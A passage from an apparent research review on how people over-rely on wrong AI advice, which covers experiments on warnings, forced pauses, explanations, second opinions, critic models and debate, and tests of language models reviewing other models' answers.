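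Even so, when participants in this group asked for the assistant's answer and it was wrong, they followed it 57.7% of the time. Their accuracy when the assistant was wrong was 18.7 points lower than without it, compared with 11.7 points lower in the control group. Each participant solved only one puzzle without AI, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance. But there is no sign that money and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, measured against having no AI.

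The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Participants who followed the assistant and then saw "incorrect" learned at once that it made mistakes. Office workers seldom find out so quickly. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback and found smaller gains. That would fit with feedback causing much of the improvement, although the film questions were also much harder to reason about than the puzzles.

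Time pressure didn't clearly change how often people followed wrong AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, and participants with the limit opened the AI chat slightly less often. When participants opened the chat and got wrong advice, they followed it 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% with one.

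Under time pressure, participants were less able to replace a wrong answer with a right one. In the pooled data, they rejected wrong advice and solved the puzzle in 6.2% of cases, and rejected it but still failed in 13.8%. Time pressure also made an accurate assistant more useful. Under the time limit, people who used the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People who used it once or never solved 34.0%.

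### Trust and warmth

Trust in AI was the most consistent personal predictor of following wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often in that experiment, but there was no measurable difference in the second. People who enjoy effortful thinking used the assistant less in the first experiment. In the pooled data, both they and people with higher intelligence test scores were more likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle.

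Yazan and colleagues found a similar pattern when people could leave the chatbot and search the web. Participants who trusted chatbots more agreed with more wrong answers and opened fewer outside sources, but they were also more accurate when the chatbot was right. Since greater trust went with accepting more answers, both right and wrong, a measure that only lowered trust might reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

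Whether people checked the chatbot's answer depended far more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 never visited one. Errors in the chatbot's answers had no measurable effect on whether people looked elsewhere.

In both projects, participants rated their trust after the task. Relying on the assistant may have led them to report more trust, so these correlations don't establish that trust caused the reliance. Yazan and colleagues assigned the chatbot's tone at random, which gives better evidence of cause. The warm version had the same factual content as the neutral one, but it opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

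Participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when it came from the warm chatbot. They didn't measurably check less, and their accuracy on those questions didn't clearly fall. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

The finding about warmth is tentative. The effect on agreement with wrong answers was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the effect across all answers was not (p = 0.077). Participants also rated the neutral chatbot fairly warm (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 5.7 for the warm one), so the contrast between the two was modest.

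The experiment may have understated over-reliance in general because the researchers removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. They took this as a lack of effort, but some of those people may have been the most trusting users.

Participants who scored higher on chatbot literacy (knowledge of how chatbots work) were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But participants who said they knew a topic well agreed with wrong answers more often, perhaps because the answers sounded like something they half remembered.

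### Radiologists and physicians

Self-reported familiarity is a poor measure of professional expertise. The mammography experiment mentioned earlier was an early test with professionals. Dratsch and colleagues published it in 2023, before most hospitals had any experience with language models. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had invented the product and prepared the suggestions themselves. Each suggestion gave a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks.

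The wrong suggestions came only after 10 right ones, to establish the system's credibility. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right and 19.8% when they were wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and the most experienced group fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. These falls combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice.

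An AI that misses something can mislead experts too. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, and the additional misses were errors of omission.

In a later randomized trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other. Because all the participants had been trained, the trial shows that training didn't fully protect them from the model's errors, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

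Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to a plausible adviser.

Physicians don't accept everything a model suggests either. In another randomized trial, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on complex cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why they gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, which would be under-reliance.

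Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 2026) studied errors that a working system made on its own. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with the AI's suggestions visible in some and hidden in others. The system generated suggestions even when they were hidden, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestions.

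When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestions gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for those who didn't see them. Because some diagnoses would have matched anyway, the 17-point difference is a better estimate of over-reliance than the full 55.8%. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a slight decrease to a large increase. Across all consultations, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the AI's help and 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system.

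Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, also used real model output. They asked 28 physicians to diagnose five cases each, first alone, then with a model's list of ten possible diagnoses, and finally with its reasoning as well. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the specialists didn't. When the model's list lacked the right diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve or got worse.

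Yu and colleagues put physicians who got worse in the same category as those who merely failed to improve. Only the physicians who got worse are evidence of over-reliance, because there is no reason to expect improvement from a list without the right diagnosis. The study's design would suit the narrower definition of over-reliance well, since every physician gave a first answer before seeing the advice.

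*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals below their unaided level. In line with earlier findings on expertise, it also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than others, so the people who benefit most from good advice also appear to be the most easily misled by bad advice.

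### Applying the results to ordinary work

Marcoccia and colleagues provide some independent support for Shaw and Nave's main findings, using different tasks and a different model. Both teams found that access to AI raised people's confidence, and that people with access to an AI that gave wrong answers were less accurate than people without AI. The difference in accuracy was roughly 12 to 20 percentage points in the conditions without extra money or time pressure. The direction of the effect seems well established for short questions, but several features of the experiments make it uncertain how large the effect is at work.

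The number of errors people pass on depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. The assistant was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and almost always in those of Marcoccia and colleagues. In the puzzle experiment, the acceptance rate for wrong answers was 79.8%, and participants with the assistant asked for and adopted a wrong answer on about 21% of all puzzles. If the analyst's AI system were wrong in 2% of reports and she accepted 90% of the wrong ones, she would pass on an error in 1.8% of her reports.

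The experiments also don't show how often people would accept wrong answers from an AI with a different error rate, because neither team varied that rate. When errors are rare, people have less reason to check, so they could accept a larger share of the errors that do occur. Frequent errors are easier to notice, but only if people find out that the answers were wrong.

The errors were also unusually hard to spot. Shaw and Nave used mistakes that people make naturally, and Yazan and colleagues chose the most common misleading answer from search results. Some workplace errors are just as plausible, but others are obvious to anyone who opens the source. The analyst, for example, can compare the €42 million figure with the accounts. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, so participants could check the assistant's answer only by solving the puzzle again.

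Access to sources doesn't guarantee a successful check either. When the chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was wrong, participants who opened more web pages were not measurably more accurate. This was a hard test because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. A reader could probably answer the revenue question much faster from a company's published accounts.

The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Marcoccia and colleagues found that even 10 cents per question made people consult the AI less, so the risk of a lawsuit or a harmed patient might make them considerably more careful. But workers often bear only some of the consequences of an error and may never learn about it, whereas Shaw and Nave's most careful participants had their own money at stake and learned the result after every answer.

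## Experiments on warnings, forced pauses and second opinions

Designers of AI tools have tried to reduce over-reliance by warning users, making them stop and think, showing them explanations or sources, and giving them a second opinion. Any of these may lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but their judgement has improved only if they don't reject right answers just as readily.

Suppose an AI system gives the analyst 100 figures, 80 right and 20 wrong, and she accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. She lets 12 errors through and rejects 8 correct figures. After a warning, she accepts 75% of the right figures and 45% of the wrong ones, so she lets 9 errors through but rejects 20 correct figures. The gap between her acceptance rates is 30 percentage points in both cases, so the warning made her more suspicious without making her better at spotting errors. If she had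 instead checked some figures against the accounts, and so accepted 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the gap would have widened to 60 points.

A study has to include right answers as well as wrong ones to tell whether people are judging better or are just more suspicious. Money and feedback improved judgement in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. Warnings and forced pauses are easier to build into a product, but the evidence for them is weaker.

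### Warnings

The most familiar warning is a standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". It appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help the user tell them apart. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they reviewed. In one experiment they describe, Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students either the standard ChatGPT notice or no warning. The notice made no measurable difference to whether the students took the chatbot's diagnostic advice.

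*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, in which a misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning. A simple disclaimer, tested in the first experiment, had no effect. A stronger warning before the article lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general, but it didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. The article influenced people whether they thought a human or an AI had written it, which may explain why lowering their trust in AI made so little difference.

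Researchers at Boston University tested a more specific warning, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. They told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The warning had no significant effect on the mathematics problems, where students still rarely checked the answers.

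Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics. Others said they checked less often because of the time limit, which imitated a work deadline. Another possible reason, based on the break-even rule, is that a warning can raise a user's estimate of the error rate, but it doesn't make a check take less effort or more likely to succeed. A reader can often check a summary by opening the source, but may have to redo a calculation to check it.

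Scientific American reports whether the students checked but not how many errors they found, so the study is evidence of more checking, but not necessarily of better judgement. Ignoring the mathematics warning may also have been harmless if ChatGPT solved the problems correctly.

A warning can also describe the situations where a system fails. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, such descriptions improved error detection and appropriate reliance across three kinds of task. Appropriate reliance includes accepting right answers, so this result is better evidence of improved judgement than a fall in acceptance would be. Blanchard and colleagues consider targeted warnings promising but the evidence for them limited.

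A notice that figures may be wrong probably wouldn't help the analyst much. With a notice that the system often takes figures from the wrong year's column, she would know where to look, so her check could be quicker and more likely to catch an error.

Some interfaces attach the warning to part of the answer, for example by highlighting the words the model is least confident about. Blanchard and colleagues report that such highlighting has changed people's behaviour in experiments, but they doubt that organisations will readily add it to their chatbots. They also describe a study in which explanations that reflected the model's internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's real accuracy. These cues vary from answer to answer, unlike a standing notice, but they can help only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If the model were confident in an error,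 the error would not be highlighted, and the lack of a highlight might even reassure the user.

### Forced pauses

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can go on. The idea comes from safety-critical work such as medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", a pause to reconsider a diagnosis. In earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing steps reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people found the most effective steps the most frustrating.

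Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on the plans that AI systems now often show before they carry out a task. In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI-written plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks. The researchers had put an error in three of the plans, and the matching drafts repeated it. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps. The material was long enough to tempt people to skim, with one task including 971 words of product reviews and a 521-word draft.

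Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was for use. One group then had to choose a step of the plan and identify an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and the control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the seeded errors.

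Over-reliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that answered the what-if question. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore supports choosing the assumptions question over the what-if question, but it doesn't support adding either to a product that has neither.

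The assumptions group also rejected error-free work less often than any other group, but none of the differences in this under-reliance was statistically significant. A real drop in both over-reliance and under-reliance would mean that participants had judged the work better and had not just become more suspicious of it.

In a second analysis, Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, and found that the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were 0.45 times those in the control group (p = 0.002). That would mean the exercise did harm. But this analysis exactly reverses the order of the four groups in the raw accuracy figures. It also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with seeded errors, where the raw figures show lower accuracy. Accidentally swapping the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback could produce this pattern, in which case the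 adjusted result would favour the assumptions exercise. Ghosh and colleagues do not offer that explanation, and they describe the adjusted order as consistent with the raw one. The two analyses can't both be right about the direction of the effect, so it remains uncertain whether the exercise reduces over-reliance.

Doing both exercises was no better than looking for assumptions alone. The groups reported similar mental effort, so the assumptions exercise didn't seem to be a burden. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, although the group that answered it had the highest over-reliance. People's ratings of a forcing step may therefore not reliably show whether it works.

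The exercises had no right or wrong answers, so a participant could pick any option and move on. They also gave participants no new evidence. Asking the analyst which year's accounts the system used might lead her to open the accounts, where she could find the error. Asking her what would happen if the revenue figure were wrong would make her think about the consequences, but she could answer without checking anything.

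### Explanations and source passages

A person checking an AI's answer against a long document can read the whole document, a few passages that a search tool picked out, or a model's explanation of the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options by assigning 54 people to each. Participants judged 15 answers that an AI system had extracted from three science news articles about threatened animals, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30% of the answers they saw were wrong. One wrong answer, for example, gave the location of a study in Scotland as Alberta.

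The first three rows of the table give the published averages. The last two are estimates calculated from them.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
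| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Let h be the share of right answers that people accept and m the share of wrong ones. With 30% of answers wrong,

answers accepted = 0.7h + 0.3m

correct judgements = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − m)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

m = (answers accepted − correct judgements + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the explanation group, m is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%.

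Overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but the explanation group was significantly worse at detecting wrong answers. It accepted them at more than twice the rate of the group with the full article. It also accepted nearly every right answer, which kept its overall accuracy from falling further.

Showing people retrieved passages instead of the full article cut the time per judgement by 28%. It also lowered their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by about 7 percentage points each, so the gap between the two rates stayed at about 65 points. The passages made people more cautious, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

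With explanations, the gap shrank to 39 points, partly because people who already accept 91% of right answers can't accept many more. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, allows for this with a measure called d′. It equals z(h) − z(m), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The estimates of d′ are about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for explanations. The explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, which is roughly the opposite of a general warning's effect.

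How much this matters depends on the error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Readers of the full article would reject about 87 right answers and accept 13 wrong ones, while readers of explanations would reject about 18 right answers and accept 30 wrong ones. Readers of explanations would make about half as many mistakes in total but accept more than twice as many wrong answers. That trade-off could suit a rough list of articles to read, but it would be a bad one for a table of drug doses.

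Irons and colleagues discarded responses on articles where participants had hardly opened the supporting material, so most of the wrong answers that the explanation group accepted came from people who had looked at an explanation and still missed the error. The form of support made no clear difference to accuracy on short facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, explanations led to lower accuracy than the full article.

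The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions, because the prompt told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. A neutral prompt might have produced more of them. The explanation group also couldn't open the article, though users of many real tools can.

Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, while citations and noticeable inconsistencies are associated with less reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

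AI explanations seem to have helped specialists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

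Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong diagnoses offer little support for their conclusion that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the text that came with the diagnosis was correct. These comparisons rest on few cases, since the diagnosis the model gave with step-by-step reasoning was wrong for only 4 of the 20 patients.

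Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave the standard answer. The reasoning still showed a benefit in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit when they included only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this restriction removes cases in which AI support made a larger difference. The study is good evidence that the advice and reasoning together raised accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning made radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice.

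When the first diagnosis on the ranked list of five was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Showing alternatives was evidently not enough to make radiologists weigh them equally. This was surprising because doctors consider alternative diagnoses partly to avoid settling on one too early, so the list might have been expected to reduce anchoring.

By contrast, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, and anyone could see where it crossed a wall. A wrong revenue figure with a fluent explanation has no such visible flaw, so the analyst would still have to check it against the accounts.

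### Assistants that coach

An assistant might also teach people to judge for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The chatbot, which used GPT-4o and web search, tried to persuade people who were wrong and supported those who were right.

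Participants were 21.3 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot than before. They changed 81% of their initially wrong answers and kept 99% of their initially right ones. However, the researchers had removed the 6 of 55 candidate items on which the chatbot gave the wrong verdict, so a participant who always agreed with it would have done very well. The study therefore can't show whether people would have resisted the chatbot when it was wrong.

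Once the chatbot was gone, participants' accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all the decline was on fake items, which people increasingly judged to be real. About a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at detecting fakes even as their performance fell, according to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

MIT News describes the decline as relative to before the study started, but the paper compares the test after the chatbot conversations in week 4 with the same test in week 0. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues accept that tiredness within a session may have contributed. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show whether people would have got worse without it. The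 later items may also have been harder.

The experiment gave every participant the same persuasive chatbot, so it did not compare AI that acts "as a coach" with AI that acts "as a crutch", although MIT News presents the lesson as a choice between the two. The researchers had a model classify the conversations by 21 strategies, such as asking guided questions or giving away the answer at the start, and then looked for correlations with accuracy on fake items.

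Guided questions correlated with higher accuracy before the chatbot's help (r = 0.46), and giving away the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy (r = −0.31). During the conversations, guided questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy (r = −0.18), which might be a short-term effect of learning. But the chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes, and some correlations will appear by chance when researchers test many strategies. To find out whether coaching works, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers, then test both groups later without AI.

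### Second opinions

A second opinion can alert the user to a possible error by disagreeing with the first answer. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this in three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024). When participants always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they over-relied less but under-relied more. The result was the same whether the second opinion came from another person or another model. So the second opinion lowered acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations, much as a general warning might.

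In some cases, letting participants choose when to ask for another person's opinion reduced over-reliance without a matching rise in under-reliance, possibly because people asked mostly when they already had doubts, so a second opinion was less likely to unsettle a correct judgement. But someone who sees nothing suspicious in a wrong answer won't ask for a second opinion.

People may also follow a second opinion that has no value. Scientific American describes an experiment by Alan Wagner, Colin Holbrook and their colleagues, in which participants classified people in images as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants' first judgements were mostly accurate, but when the robot disagreed, they changed their answers in most cases. Because the disagreement was random, following it would have introduced more errors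 than it corrected. Holbrook says the participants took the task seriously, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

In any workflow where a model reviews a person's work, frequent false alarms waste the person's time and can do further harm if the person believes them.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang et al., 2024), groups made decisions with the help of an AI's recommendation while a language model argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority view. The researchers found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately. A devil's advocate objects whether or not the recommendation is right, so any improvement in judgement has to come from the reasons it gives and the group's ability to assess them.

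### Critics and debates

A critic, unlike a devil's advocate, is supposed to object only when it finds an error. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The critic found more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs.

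So the combination had similar recall to the critic but made fewer false claims. This is evidence that people can filter a model's criticisms, at least if they can read code. The researchers also warned that an invented bug could lead a person into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. The drone experiment suggests that this risk is real, although its participants received only a verdict, with no detailed criticism.

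In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer reading-comprehension questions about stories they hadn't read and couldn't check. Two models with access to the story argued for opposing answers, and judges could see which of the models' quotations from it were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

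One answer was right and the other wrong, so the rise in accuracy means that judges got better at telling them apart. A general loss of trust in the models couldn't have produced it. The judges had two advantages that the explanation group in Irons and colleagues' study lacked. One model always argued for the right answer, and the judges could rely on the quotations. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that argue both for and against an answer.

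In office work, people rarely choose between two answers knowing that one of them is right. If the draft and the second model both take the analyst's revenue figure from the wrong year, a debate over whether it is €42 million or €43 million won't lead her to the correct figure of €24 million. Debate may also help less when judges can read the source, because they can check the answer directly.

### Telling people that another model has checked

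To measure whether people become less careful when a second model has approved an output, researchers need to vary only what people believe about that model's check.

Irons and colleagues came close to this test. They told the explanation group, "A different AI will check the answer", and said this AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, the same model, GPT-OSS:20b, generated both the answers and the explanations, and they prompted it to justify each answer. The explanations therefore looked like an independent check but were closer to the model justifying its own answers.

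These participants rated their trust in the AI that generated the answers at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the group that read the full article. They did not trust the explanations any more than the other group trusted the article. The apparent check seems to have raised their trust in the generator, and across the whole experiment, people who trusted the generator more accepted more of its answers. Irons and colleagues note that the causation could also run the other way, since people who had accepted most of the answers may have concluded that the generator was accurate.

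The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from announcing a second AI, because the explanation group also read persuasive text, had no access to the article, and saw a judgement on each answer. The shorter times don't prove that people relaxed either, since a brief explanation takes less time to read than an article.

A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same output and source. One group would hear nothing about earlier checks, and a second would be told that another model had approved the output. A third would be told about the approval and how many errors that model usually misses. The researchers would record who opened the source and how many seeded errors each group found. If the second group found fewer errors than the first, the announcement would be the cause. The third group's results would show whether disclosing the model's miss rate prevents that drop.

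## Tests of models that review other models' work

Researchers test reviewing models on answers they can grade or on documents with planted errors.

### Models that check their own answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer without outside feedback, and answer again. Accuracy fell for all four models on both maths and common-sense questions. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test often sound relevant, and the request for a review may have pushed the model to switch to one of them.

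Earlier studies had reported gains from similar procedures. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains depended on the answer key, which the researchers had used to stop the revision as soon as the answer was right. This let the model correct wrong answers without the risk of changing right ones. GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this method, but answer keys are not available outside a test.

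Later research suggests that models often fail to use knowledge they have. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. He defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it recovers from errors when the same errors appear in its own turn instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average by 89.3%.

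This result is weaker evidence than it seems for fresh-session review, in which the output arrives as part of the user's message, because the errors in that test were planted. When Tsui showed models errors that they had made themselves and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have made many of those errors because they lacked knowledge that a new conversation can't supply.

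Models did better at self-correction in other tests. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of a range of open models and found that the models often recovered, including some without training in long reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models from the R1 family reached the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the inserted error was still in their written reasoning. A reviewer could therefore find a real mistake in the reasoning and wrongly conclude that the answer is wrong too.

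According to *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), self-correction methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex problems, but reasoning models gain little from them and take much longer. These models work through a problem at length before answering, so they may already have done most of the checking.

Having a model review its own answers also seems to do less harm than it did in 2023. Zhang and Shrestha had Qwen3-8B review its answers to 1,000 maths questions in a separate call, and the number it got right rose from 783 to 788.

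### Gain over the generator and over the stronger model

For their main experiment, Zhang and Shrestha formed 48 pairs from 12 open-weight models. In each pair, each model reviewed the other's answers, which made 96 review directions. The questions covered maths, general knowledge, code and reasoning, and a program graded every answer. The researchers told each reviewer that the proposed solution might be right or wrong, and to keep it if it was right and correct it if it wasn't.

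The tests compare the accuracy of the final answers with that of the generator alone and that of the better of the two models alone. The first difference is the gain over the generator, and the second is the gain over the stronger model.

Take Qwen3-8B reviewing Llama-3.1-8B on 2,500 maths questions. Llama-3.1-8B alone was right on 40.9% and Qwen3-8B alone on 80.6%, a gap of 39.6 points before rounding. After the review, about 74% of the final answers were right. The gain over the generator was 33.2 points, but the gain over the stronger model was −6.4 points. The figures are related:

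gain over the generator = gap between the models + gain over the stronger model

33.2 = 39.6 − 6.4

Qwen3-8B would have got about 160 more questions right without seeing Llama-3.1-8B's answers, so a developer who looked only at the 33.2-point gain would overestimate how well the review worked. Zhang and Shrestha call this kind of gain "capability transfer" because the reviewer supplies answers it could have given alone. They reserve "verification" for accuracy beyond what either model achieves alone.

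| Accuracy after review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Below the generator | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the generator | 5 | 18 |
| Above the generator, below the stronger model | 22 | – |
| Above the generator, level with the stronger model | 19 | – |
| Above the stronger model | 1 | 8 |

The two middle rows don't apply to weaker reviewers, because the generator is then the stronger model. On average, review by the stronger model scored 7.6 points higher than the generator alone and 3.1 points lower than the stronger model alone. Review by the weaker model lost 1.6 points. The largest loss was 12.0 points, when Llama-3.2-3B reviewed code by Qwen3-8B.

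Review beat the stronger model in only 9 of the 96 directions, all of them in maths or general knowledge. Some of these gains may be due to chance, since about two in 96 would pass the statistical test even if review made no difference. In seven of the nine, a weaker model reviewed one that was at most 7 points better. But of the 26 weaker reviewers within 8 points of the generator, 7 improved its results and 7 made them worse.

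### Why reviewers lose right answers

The main cause is anchoring. On average across the subjects, a stronger reviewer working alone answered 605 of every 1,000 questions correctly. After reading the generator's answers, it got 117 of those 605 wrong. The generator's answer was wrong on 98 of the 117, and both models had been right separately on the other 19. The reviewer also gained 87 correct answers, 58 by keeping an answer that only the generator had got right and 29 on questions that neither model had solved alone. Its total was therefore 575, 30 fewer than without the generator.

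Weaker reviewers followed the generator even more closely. On questions that the generator got wrong but the reviewer got right when working alone, the final answer was right 40% of the time with the stronger reviewer and 17% with the weaker one. Most of the wrong final answers were the same as the generator's.

Looking at a question again doesn't cause these losses by itself. Zhang and Shrestha repeated the review with the reviewer's own earlier answer in place of the generator's. In maths, reviewers kept 467 of the 468 right answers that only they had given, compared with 306 when they reviewed the generator's answers. In general knowledge, they kept 449 of 493, compared with 218.

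The instruction to keep a correct solution might have encouraged reviewers to agree. In four directions, the researchers replaced it with an instruction to solve the question and write down an answer before reading the proposed solution. Reviewers kept 55% of the right answers that only they had, compared with 61% under the original instructions, so committing to an answer first didn't help.

The reviewer received the question and the proposed solution in the same call, so the solution could influence its answer from the start. When a reviewer wrote a right answer and the generator was wrong, the reviewer kept its answer in 143 of 144 cases. Most of the harm occurred earlier, as the reviewer wrote its answer. When that answer differed from the one the reviewer had given alone, it matched the generator's in 270 of 479 cases. The maths reviewer also often skipped this step and wrote a separate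 answer for only 211 of 500 questions in one direction and 310 in the other.

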